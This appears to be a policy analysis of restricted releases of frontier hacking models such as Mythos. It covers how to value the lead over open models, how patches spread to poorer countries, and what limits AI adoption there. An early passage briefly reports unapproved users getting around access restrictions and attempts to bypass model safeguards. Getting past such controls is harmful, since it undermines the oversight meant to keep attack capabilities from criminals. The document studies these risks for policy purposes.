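Some unapproved people may get access to a restricted model before an open equivalent exists. The clearest known case is the Discord group that reached Mythos Preview on its launch day. Suspected rogue actors also got around Anthropic's regional controls, but those cases concerned Claude models generally and do not show that anyone reached Mythos. These reports cannot show how often unapproved people get in, because they include only the intrusions that someone noticed.

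The harm an intruder can do depends on what they steal. A stolen login gives them temporary use of a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can look for suspicious requests and close the account. Stolen weights would end the restriction permanently.

Since June, attackers have also been able to try bypassing the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos. Fasano and colleagues reported that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. But a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the US government's order in June, so the restriction is effective only as long as those safeguards work.

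### How to value the delay

The value of a delay depends on the length of the lead, the share of flaws that defenders fix during it, and the harm they avoid as a result. A simple model needs five quantities:

- **L** is the lead in months.
- **h** is the extra harm that attackers would do each month if they had the capability.
- **f** is the share of that harm that defenders prevent after the lead ends, because of repairs they would not have made without it.
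- **T** is how many months attackers would otherwise have gone on exploiting those flaws.
- **c** is the monthly cost to legitimate users who are refused access.

The restriction prevents h × L of harm while it lasts and f × h × T afterwards, and it costs c × L. It is worthwhile if the total harm prevented exceeds the cost.

In an example with invented figures, attackers would do $100 million of extra harm a month and would have exploited the old flaws for a year after the lead, while exclusion costs legitimate users $80 million a month. A six-month lead lets defenders prevent 30% of the later harm, and a three-month lead lets them prevent 15%.

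| | Six-month lead | Three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented during the lead | $600 million | $300 million |
| Harm prevented afterwards | $360 million | $180 million |
| Cost to excluded users | $480 million | $240 million |
| Net benefit | $480 million | $240 million |

Researchers know the lead better than the other quantities. It was roughly five to seven months for Mythos Preview, and the broader measurements of hacking ability give similar figures.

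They know much less about f. A flaw that Project Glasswing's partners found counts towards f only if somebody repairs it and users install the repair. A published repair can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. For six releases, the model turned these fixes into working exploits that needed only one click, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

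The harm, h, is the most disputed quantity. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an argument from earlier in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. Lambert's evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A run of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed, as did reports that hackers had stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert still largely held the original view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

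Neither the quiet month nor the busy one shows how much harm the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Mythos's weights had been public in April 2026. Defenders disclose flaws too, so a surge in disclosures may mean that they are working harder. The quiet month may mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that Project Glasswing's partners had already repaired the most valuable targets, which would be evidence that the restriction worked.

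The loss to excluded users, c, is just as uncertain. An estimate would have to include the attacks that defenders could have stopped if they had not been refused access, and the extra time that work took with a weaker model. No one appears to have added these up.

### What a short lag does to each argument

AISI found in July that open models were still at least four months behind the frontier. Uren (2026) therefore overstated their progress in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, which argued in June that they had closed the gap. The argument is also a weak objection to a restriction that Anthropic had described from the outset as a head start.

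A shorter lead reduces both the protection and the harm from exclusion. In the example above, halving the lead halves both, so the restriction remains worthwhile. Someone who dismisses the protection because it lasts only six months should accept that the exclusion from that model is just as brief. Likewise, a developer that tells excluded countries they will soon catch up is admitting that attackers will too.

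As a lead gets shorter, the protection it gives and the harm it does to excluded countries may not shrink at the same rate. If a software company needs two months to check a flaw and distribute the fix, a three-month lead leaves only one month to find the flaw. Very short leads may therefore do nearly as much harm as longer ones while allowing few repairs. This problem is worse in biology, where defences take longer to reach people. Even a short exclusion can also do lasting harm, for example when excluded researchers lose a race for a drug patent.

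The lag also recurs with each new model. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the same month Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted users. A country whose defenders never get approval will therefore stay some months behind, much as Leicht predicted. Most criminals will be behind by the same amount, so the country is at a disadvantage mainly against attackers with their own frontier models, such as the most capable states.

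Defenders without early access lose the chance to prepare. A response team in Ghana that relies on open models gets each new hacking capability on the same day as the gangs it faces. It may also have to rent servers, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer. If Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt are right that attackers adopt new tools faster, the gangs will use the model first. Approving the team for access while the restricted model is still ahead of open ones would give it the same head start as Glasswing's partners, without shortening the wait for attackers, provided the team kept its access secure.

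## Whether protection reaches countries without access

A response team in Ghana that is never approved to use a restricted model can still benefit if approved users repair software that Ghana uses. These shared repairs are a large part of the case for Project Glasswing, and Anthropic argued in May 2026 that they would reduce the risk for billions of people.

Ghana's systems stay exposed to a software flaw until somebody finds it, confirms that it is real and reports it, the maintainer writes a patch, and somebody in Ghana installs it.

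### From a flaw to a patch

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks flaws in open-source software through every step except installation of the fix. Its figures cover flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
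| The maintainer received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 |
| The maintainer released a patch | 629 |

Nearly two-thirds of the reports went straight to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms.

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws in these reports, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled over the same period, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The May figures come from a post on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), which copied them from the dashboard.

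The work is slow because people have to do most of it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that were still unpatched. It also pointed out that most reports were recent, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them more than five months later. Anthropic may be missing some repairs, because maintainers don't always announce them.

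Outsiders have questioned the figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the data and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while Anthropic's more detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone could compare the two counts.

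Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. If the maintainers are right, the backlog and the original discoveries are less dangerous than they look. The outside firms, however, gave the same rating as Claude 88% of the time.

The dashboard leaves out flaws that companies found in their own products, where repairs seem to go faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because, according to Anthropic, they were working on their own code. The case for shared protection is therefore strongest for software from large companies and weaker for open-source projects that depend on volunteers.

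### From a patch to an installed patch

Firefox normally updates itself, so a clinic in Malawi needs little more than an internet connection to get Mozilla's repairs. Other software takes more work to update. Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, and the library's maintainers patched it. But manufacturers build wolfSSL into their own products, so each manufacturer also has to release an update, and the device's owner has to install it.

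DHIS2, an open-source system for health records and statistics, is a good test of whether protection reaches countries without access, because its main users are poorer countries. More than 75 low- and middle-income countries rely on it as their national health information system, according to DHIS2. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-FW0V6SAJ · dhis2/dhis2-core* (2026) gives most of the timeline for one serious flaw in the software that only someone with an account could exploit.

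| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 April | Claude found the flaw |
| 7 May | A security firm sent the report to the maintainers |
| 8 June | The maintainers released a patch |
| 21 July | The US government's catalogue of flaws listed it |
| 17 August | Anthropic published the details |

The patch came out 53 days after the discovery, and no health ministry needed access to a restricted model to get it. This outcome is close to what supporters of restriction promise. But Anthropic credits the discovery to Claude without saying which model, so the case does not show that finding the flaw required Mythos.

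The maintainers even patched three old versions they no longer supported. A ministry could use these patches only if it was already running the last release of its version, as DHIS2 explained to users. The maintainers also hadn't run their usual tests to check that the patched versions still worked.

Many countries run old versions of DHIS2, according to *Upgrading MoH DHIS2 Version*, an undated post on the DHIS2 forum. Its author had looked into the reasons and thought that retraining users was a minor problem, and that the bigger one was that ministries had no spare server to test an upgrade on before using it with real data. Some also used locally built apps that stopped working after an upgrade, and couldn't get the developers to fix them.

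Nobody appears to have published figures on how quickly organisations in poorer countries install patches. Even in the United Kingdom, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, according to government figures cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025). A World Bank study reported by eTrade for all put cybersecurity spending at $1 per person in India and Mexico and $30 in the United States and Canada. Lower spending probably means slower patching, but we can't infer from these figures how much slower.

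Those who install a fix late may be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw, because attackers can use published fixes to build exploits, as GLM-5.3 did for Firefox. The DHIS2 flaw was officially listed six weeks after the patch, which gave ministries some time to upgrade, though anyone watching the public code could have noticed the change earlier. A ministry that took three months to upgrade would have run software with a publicly documented flaw for about half that time.

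### What the patches miss

Software that only one country uses, such as a national tax system, benefits little from Project Glasswing. If the local contractor that wrote it has closed, there may also be nobody to repair it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, which is about the United States, notes that some flaws will need custom patches for a single system. This gap may matter more in poorer countries, because cyber incidents in emerging markets affect government far more than any other sector, according to the World Bank's *Beyond just IT*.

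Private suppliers can create the same problem. In July 2024, criminals attacked a company that provided technology to small banks across rural India. The attack disrupted payment systems at nearly 300 institutions, and customers couldn't withdraw cash or pay digitally. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide to Mythos* (2026) uses this case to show how one weak supplier can harm many poor customers, and says it is unclear whether Glasswing's protection would reach small banks and mobile money companies at all.

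Old software is another gap, because maintainers usually stop patching versions they no longer support. The National Cyber Security Centre warned in April that Mythos would lead to more frequent disclosures, and that organisations with old or unsupported systems might have few ways to respond (O'Shea, 2026, *Advice on Anthropic’s Mythos Preview cybersecurity model*).

Even when a patch exists, somebody has to test and install it. Chatham House described a self-spreading program that hit more than 200,000 computer systems in 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. About two months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the program used.

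Murphy and Stone call organisations like these "trailing-edge organizations". They rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches slowly. Until recently this was often a reasonable risk, because attacks took skilled labour and there were far more weak targets than skilled criminals.

AI could change that calculation. Suppose that breaking into a small clinic takes $5,000 worth of a criminal's time, and one attempt in five earns a $10,000 ransom. The average return is $2,000, so the criminal would lose an average of $3,000 per attempt and looks for a richer victim. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $500, the same attempt makes an average profit of $1,500, and the clinic becomes worth attacking even though its defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone also expected AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so that even today's best defenders would no longer patch fast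 enough.

While a restriction keeps a cheap attack tool away from criminals, it protects the clinic even if the clinic never installs a patch. Once criminals get a comparable model, only the patches the clinic has installed protect it. An organization that patches slowly therefore gets most of its benefit from the restriction before then, a period that lasted about five to seven months for Mythos Preview.

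### India and the European Union

Some governments asked for access to the model because they did not want to rely on others' repairs. India's technology ministry and the software industry's trade body held meetings to seek access, and India was later among the countries in Glasswing's June expansion. But Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that fewer than ten Indian organisations, some public and some private, had been approved. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations disclosed their names.

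On 13 July, S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry, said the government was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities for access to Mythos. US export restrictions were one obstacle. According to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), India's national response team, CERT-In, had set up a "war room" where it used other models to find and fix flaws. Krishnan called this a dry run for when Mythos became available.

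Officials estimated that the substitutes had 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities but did not explain what they had measured. The figure could mean that the substitutes found about two-thirds as many flaws, or it could be a rough impression. The substitutes were plausibly useful, since Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits, and CERT-In mainly needed to find and repair flaws.

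The European Union also had to negotiate. On 1 June, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then, ENISA also had OpenAI's latest models.

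Public reports don't show whether ENISA used the earlier Mythos Preview over the summer. If it started with Mythos 5 in September, it had only an eight-week head start before anyone could download the comparable Kimi K3.1 Pro. The EU has 27 member countries, a large market and the power to regulate AI companies. A country without these advantages might not have gained access until a comparable model was already public.

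### Authorities without the model

Public reports from Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia mostly show authorities preparing for AI-assisted attacks without access to Mythos. Eight days after Anthropic announced the model, Singapore's cybersecurity agency told organisations to patch all serious flaws, require more than a password to log in and remove permissions that staff didn't need, Dawn reported. None of these steps requires a frontier model. In Europe, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that lack of access was "no excuse for doing nothing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026). Large banks were also sharing findings that could warn smaller ones.

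African authorities have similar concerns. In September, Rakiya Yusuf of Nigeria's central bank warned that a weakness in one bank, payment company or technology supplier could spread through the whole financial system, according to Ujah's *Nigeria* (2026). Kenya's central bank was finalising guidance on AI, according to The Standard's *IMF boss warns global system not ready for AI cyber threats*. In Ghana, the central bank governor used the term "agent swarm" when discussing recent cyberattacks, according to B&FT's *The banking cyber-attacks* (2026). The term suggests many AI agents working together, but we can't tell from it which model the attackers used or whether a patch would have stopped them.

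Attackers can also do harm with generally available models. The Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) described an Anthropic report on people who used Claude for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. Its case studies included Kenya, Sudan, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Latin American governments have also had serious cyberattacks. At a forum on developing economies, summarized in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #3 Cyberdefense and AI in Developing Economies*, Luis Adrián Salazar described Costa Rica's experience and called for concrete plans for such countries. Philipp Grabensee urged them to make deals with major powers for access to models. India and the EU tried roughly that, but they have far more to offer in return than Costa Rica does.

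### Sharing results without sharing the model

In August 2026, Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's results to customers who could not use the model directly. It reasoned that misuse is most likely when people can write their own prompts. If a product returns only a list of flaws or a suggested patch, an attacker has much less opportunity to steer the model towards building a weapon.

The main product is Claude Security. A customer selects a program that it owns, and Mythos 5 searches the code for flaws. For each flaw, the customer gets a severity rating, a confidence estimate, and a suggested repair. A person has to review and approve every patch. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. For help with the repair, the customer uses whichever models its plan already includes.

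Claude Security could help with the local software that Glasswing's partners ignore. A tax ministry, for example, could scan its own system without waiting for Microsoft or a volunteer to do it. The ministry would need the source code, which a contractor may not have handed over, and a programmer who could judge the suggested repairs.

It would also need a Claude Enterprise plan, since only customers on that plan can use the Mythos scans. Anthropic charges for the tokens the scans use but adds no separate fee. At Mythos 5's launch price, the earlier example of one pass through a million lines of code would cost about $150, plus any charges for the plan itself. A government could probably afford an occasional scan, but a small hospital might not want a business plan just for this.

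Hospitals and utilities may get these results more easily through security products they already use. Anthropic said in August that it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their tools, and described these versions as "coming soon". The security companies' customers would then see alerts or patches without dealing with Anthropic. This would reach many organisations that could never pass Red Team vetting, but only those that can afford the products.

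At the same time, Anthropic launched the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund for open-source security. It supports organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate the work in ways others can copy, or redesign software to prevent whole types of attack. The first grants will be for a few larger pilots.

The fund provides Claude credits rather than cash. At $150 each, $35 million would pay for more than 230,000 of those million-line scans, though writing and testing patches would use many more tokens. Credits can help if the models take over more of the checking and repair work. But most maintainers lack time, and credits can't pay a volunteer to take a month off from another job.

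### Why access may not be enough

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argued in *Beyond Glasswing* that developers and governments were paying too much attention to who could use the models. They supported limiting access for a while, and had proposed something like Project Glasswing a year earlier. But they compared these limits to a pandemic lockdown, which gives time to develop a vaccine and is wasted if nobody makes and distributes one.

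They proposed that governments use the time in three stages. The first is triage, or deciding whom to help first. A government could start with companies that already protect many customers, or with services such as water and electricity, where an attack would do the most damage.

The second stage, translation, turns a powerful model into a tool that a particular organisation can use. A water company can't let an AI agent experiment on the pumps that supply a city. Ee and Kraprayoon suggested that national laboratories build digital copies of such systems, so that engineers could test the tools safely and operators could say what they needed. Their example was a US programme spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, including work on digital copies of hospital systems.

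The last stage is distribution. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted governments to pay for engineers to work inside under-resourced organisations and install the tools alongside the staff there. They doubted that the market would do this on its own, because small utilities and hospitals are scattered customers with little money.

On this view, giving a response team in Malawi a Mythos account would achieve little if the team had nobody to check the findings. India seems to have understood this when it practised with weaker models. But staff shortages elsewhere are a poor reason to refuse access to a team that has enough people, and some teams may find it easier to recruit and train staff once they have a good tool.

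The proposal also depends on a rich government to pay for it. Ee and Kraprayoon wanted the work to extend beyond the United States, but they wrote mainly about its allies, which would leave out most of the countries with the weakest defences. Aid donors could pay for similar work elsewhere, and the health sector already has a model for it. A network of local groups provides technical help with DHIS2 in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries, according to DHIS2. These groups know which ministries run old versions and could help them test upgrades. DHIS2 also reported that local staff who handled health data had been dismissed or furloughed because of cuts to American aid, but an informal survey suggested that countries' own systems had stayed online.

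### Medicines from restricted biology models

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy, so it can reach Malawi on the day it comes out. A drug discovered with a restricted biology model takes much longer to help anyone, because a company has to test it on people, manufacture it and get it to patients. OpenAI accepts applications for GPT-Rosalind from eligible organisations in any country, but most people can benefit from such a model only as patients.

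Medicines can reach poor countries on a large scale when someone pays for them. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, has helped immunise more than 1.2 billion children in lower-income countries since 2000. If a company in Boston used a restricted model to design a better pneumonia vaccine, it could recover its costs in rich countries while donors bought doses for poorer ones. Children in Malawi might then benefit even if no Malawian scientist used the model.

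This works much less well for diseases found mainly in poor countries. Suppose a drug for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, would cost $300 million to develop and bring in only $50 million. If a restricted model halved the development cost, a company would still lose $100 million, so it would not start the project. But the subsidy needed to break even would fall from $250 million to $100 million. A charity or government could therefore support more such projects with the same money, but each would still need the kind of subsidy that Danzon and Towse had in mind.

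Scientists in the affected countries have the strongest reasons to work on these diseases, but small laboratories there may struggle to pass the vetting. Developers also have good reason to treat some of the diseases cautiously. Research on Ebola and Lassa fever, which mainly affect African countries, can overlap with research on biological weapons.

A developer that justifies its restrictions by their benefits to other countries therefore has a particular reason to help these laboratories qualify. For example, an approved university could run the model for a laboratory in Uganda or Sierra Leone, checking each request and sending back the results. The laboratory would choose the research questions, so the work would not depend on whether a company in a rich country expected to profit.

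## Permission, price or infrastructure: what limits AI use in poorer countries

A laboratory in Uganda needs a company's approval to use a restricted biology model, but its staff can use an ordinary chatbot without approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer free versions of their chatbots in most countries. People in poorer countries still use AI much less than people in richer ones, so permission and price can't be the only obstacles.

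The obstacles also combine. Suppose a developer lets 100 rural clinics use its chatbot for free. Forty of them have reliable electricity and internet. The chatbot handles the local language well enough at 20 of those 40, and staff at 10 of those 20 know how to use it. Ten clinics therefore use the chatbot, and giving all 100 a stronger model would add no users. Economists call an obstacle a binding constraint if removing it alone would increase use. In this example, infrastructure, language and skills are binding, while permission and price are not.

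### How much less poorer countries use AI

Microsoft regularly estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 economies. It starts with anonymous usage data from devices running its software, then adjusts for how many people in each country have a suitable device and for use on mobile phones (Misra, Wang and colleagues, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, 2025). The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone, because Microsoft has to infer more of the use there.

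The figures below come from two Microsoft reports, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), and, for the latest quarter, from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026).

| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

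The difference between the North's share and the South's grew in every period, but the North's stayed at about 1.8 times the South's, so use was growing at roughly the same percentage rate in both. The South's share rose by 0.8 percentage points in the latest quarter. At that pace, it would take about four years to reach the North's current level.

OpenAI's 2025 study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations found that adoption had grown over four times faster in low- and middle-income countries than in wealthier ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI study shows ChatGPT adoption widening*. The gap between countries can still widen when this happens. If use rises from 1% to 4% of people in a poorer country and from 20% to 30% in a richer one, it has quadrupled in the poorer country and grown by half in the richer one, but the gap has increased from 19 to 26 percentage points.

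The term "low- and middle-income" covers very different countries. Liu and Wang, two World Bank economists, found that by March 2024 middle-income economies such as India and Brazil produced more than half of ChatGPT's traffic, while low-income economies such as Malawi produced less than 1%.

Anthropic's *Economic Index* divides each country's share of all use of Claude, the company's chatbot, by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

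Poorer countries have not been catching up on this measure. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) found no evidence that low-use countries were gaining on the others. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use by February, up from 45%. Over the same months, low-use American states kept catching up with the rest. Claude may have spread more evenly among states than among countries because the states share a language, a currency and mostly good internet connections.

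A late start might matter even if the gap eventually closes. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The advantage was still three or four points when the company compared people doing similar tasks. Practice may have made the longer-term users better at using Claude, but the same pattern would appear if people who got little out of it had stopped using it before six months.

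### What income explains

Countries with 1% higher income per person use Claude about 0.7% more per person, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a country ten times as rich per person as another would be expected to use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Anthropic based the estimate on a million conversations from one week in November 2025. It located users by IP address and excluded countries with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample, which probably removed many of the poorest countries.

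Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that a single worldwide figure for the link between income and AI use hides large differences between countries. Strauss divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income. A 1% higher income was associated with 0.76% more use in the poorest group, 0.44% more in the middle group and 0.63% more in the richest. The poorest group included India and Indonesia, while the middle group ran from South Africa to Poland and included Brazil, Mexico and Thailand.

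Strauss concluded that middle-income countries were using AI more than their wealth would predict, and credited education, knowledge of English, infrastructure and regulation. The weaker relationship between income and AI use in these countries shows that income explains less of the difference between Brazil and Thailand than between two very poor countries. But Strauss's estimates related use only to income, so they don't show what explains the rest.

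Even a strong correlation between national income and AI use would not show that price is the obstacle. Richer countries also have steadier electricity, longer schooling and more office workers, and any of these could raise AI use. Anthropic warned that it could not tell whether income itself drives adoption or is a proxy for these conditions.

Some evidence suggests that price affects what people use AI for. Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude conversations in poorer countries, and Anthropic suggested this may be partly because a free plan is enough for homework but not for complex work such as software engineering. A free chatbot could therefore give many people in a poor country access to AI but not to its most valuable uses. Low-priced plans such as ChatGPT Go help only as far as their limits allow.

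AI use also varies widely among rich countries. In the second quarter of 2026, about 33% of working-age Americans used AI, which put the United States 21st in Microsoft's ranking, according to 凤凰网. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with more than 70%. Americans have better access to restricted models than anyone else, so permission does not explain why they trail the Emirates. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reported that, among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use, some used three times as much of its advanced reasoning per person as others, and that income alone did not account for the difference. The article promoted OpenAI's work with governments, so the company had a reason to stress gaps that governments can close.

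Each company's figures also reflect who its customers are. Strauss found that the Gulf states used Claude less than their wealth would predict, while Microsoft estimates that one of them ranks first in the world for AI use. A low score in Anthropic's index may mean that people prefer another company's chatbot.

### Electricity, computing power and language

Nearly four billion people, about half the world, lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. Changes to a developer's release policy or prices would not directly give them access. Microsoft also found that the gap in use widened sharply among countries with GDP per person below $20,000, and that in some of the least developed countries fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI.

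Computing power is even more unevenly spread. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, mapped where the largest cloud companies keep the GPUs that they rent to the public. They sorted countries into three groups:

- **Compute North** countries host chips powerful enough to develop new AI models.
- **Compute South** countries host chips that are better suited to running models that someone has already developed.
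- **Compute Desert** countries host no such chips at all.

A student in a Compute Desert can still use ChatGPT, because the model runs on OpenAI's servers in another country. Local chips matter more to a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records abroad, or to a university that wants to run a large open model without relying on a foreign host. Lehdonvirta's team argued that a government can more easily regulate AI systems that run on its own territory, so a Compute Desert has less influence over the systems its people use.

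Language also limits AI use. Microsoft found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for models to learn from. Within Asia, use grew fastest in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in the first quarter of 2026, which Microsoft attributed partly to models getting better at Asian languages. South Korea and Japan are rich, so this growth is weak evidence about what would happen in Malawi, but it suggests that people who already have good internet connections will use AI more once it works in their language.

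Using a model also costs more in some languages, because developers charge by the token. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, which its developer usually builds from text dominated by a few major languages. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a less common language may need several. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

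Developers can remove much of this difference. When OpenAI changed its token list for GPT-4o in 2024, it published the effect on a short greeting in 20 languages. The Hindi version fell from 90 tokens to 31 and the English version from 27 to 24, so Hindi went from using 3.3 times as many tokens as English to 1.3 times as many. The 20 languages included six from South Asia but none from sub-Saharan Africa.

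A charity that runs a health advice line can use these ratios to estimate its bill. At Fable 5.2's output price, a million answers that take 200 tokens each in English would cost $8,000. The same answers would cost about $10,300 in a language that needs 1.3 times as many tokens, and about $26,700 in one that needs 3.3 times as many. A much cheaper model might be good enough, but the ratios between languages would be similar if its developer had built the token list in the same way.

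### How an IMF model treats access

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated how much AI could add to output in different parts of the world over ten years. Their paper is the source of the IMF warning that advanced economies could gain more than twice as much as low-income ones. In their model, a region's productivity gain depends on three things:

- **Exposure** is the share of workers in jobs whose tasks overlap heavily with what AI can do.
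- **Preparedness** is a score for digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.
- **Access** is the availability of advanced chips, data centres, data and international partnerships.

The model starts with an estimated gain for a benchmark country. It multiplies this by the region's preparedness and exposure relative to the benchmark, and then by the region's access, where 1 means unrestricted:

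gain in region = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure in region) ÷ (preparedness × exposure in benchmark) × access

For example, in businesses and services that mainly serve local customers, such as shops, schools and hospitals, 47% of workers in low-income countries are in highly exposed jobs, compared with 67% in the United States, a ratio of about 0.7. Preparedness in low-income countries is a little under half the American score. Multiplying the two ratios shows that these sectors gain about a third as much productivity as their American counterparts, even when both have full access.

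The main simulations assume full access everywhere. They use two assumptions about how much AI raises productivity, because economists disagree widely about it.

| Region | Extra output after ten years, high estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
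| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Even without restrictions on access, the United States gains twice as much from AI as low-income countries do. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work people do, since a farm labourer can use a chatbot for fewer tasks than an accountant can.

In another simulation, Cerutti and colleagues cut access to 0.5 in low-income countries and in all emerging economies except China. They chose this value, without measuring it, to represent export restrictions and hardware shortages. The cut reduced the output gain in those countries by about one percentage point on average from the high estimate. The American gain was then more than three times that of low-income countries. Emerging economies lost more than low-income ones because they were better prepared and could have done more with the technology.

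They also tested what would happen if each developing country became as well prepared as the best-prepared country in its group. For low-income countries, this raised the preparedness score from 0.38 to 0.48, which increased their productivity gain by about a quarter. Raising access from 0.5 to 1 would double the gain, but this effect is larger only because the access simulation assumed such a severe shortage. Large differences between regions remained even with better preparedness.

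These results don't directly estimate how much vetting harms poorer countries, because "access" in the model mainly means hardware and data. One could adapt the model by estimating the share of AI's productivity gain that depends on restricted abilities. If the share were 2%, access would fall from 1 to 0.98, and output would fall by about 0.04 percentage points, a twenty-fifth of the loss in the simulation. The 2% is invented, though it seems plausible while developers restrict only hacking and advanced biology. It would be far too low if general-purpose models became as scarce as Leicht feared. The model also leaves out cyberattacks, so it can't estimate the harm that restrictions prevent.

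The exposure figures may be too low for poorer countries. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could already do alone. Users outside high-income countries gave answers about ten percentage points higher than users in them. But the survey covered only people who already used Claude regularly, and in a poor country such people are more likely to be programmers than farmers.

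### What the development agencies assessed

UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, organised its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* around infrastructure, data and skills. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* set out four similar foundations: connectivity, computing power, local data and skills. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025), warned that AI could widen inequality between countries because they start with such different infrastructure, skills and institutions.

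All three appeared before Project Glasswing, so none could assess a release like that of Mythos. UNCTAD came closest to discussing release decisions, since it supported open-source AI as a way to spread the technology. Cerutti and colleagues also thought that open models such as DeepSeek's could help countries that lacked the best chips. Both considered whether poorer countries could build and adapt AI, but neither estimated what a country loses when a developer refuses access to that country's defenders or scientists.

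The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the newest assessment, came out in August 2026, after the first restricted releases. It argued that developing countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, but that they must adapt imported tools to local languages, institutions and data. It favoured low-cost "small AI" that works by text message, voice call or basic phone. Its main response to suppliers' power was to advise governments to make sure their systems can work with several providers, so that they don't depend on one company.

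That advice would protect a government whose supplier raised its prices or withdrew a chatbot, but it would not help much with a restricted hacking model, which may have only one or two suppliers at first.

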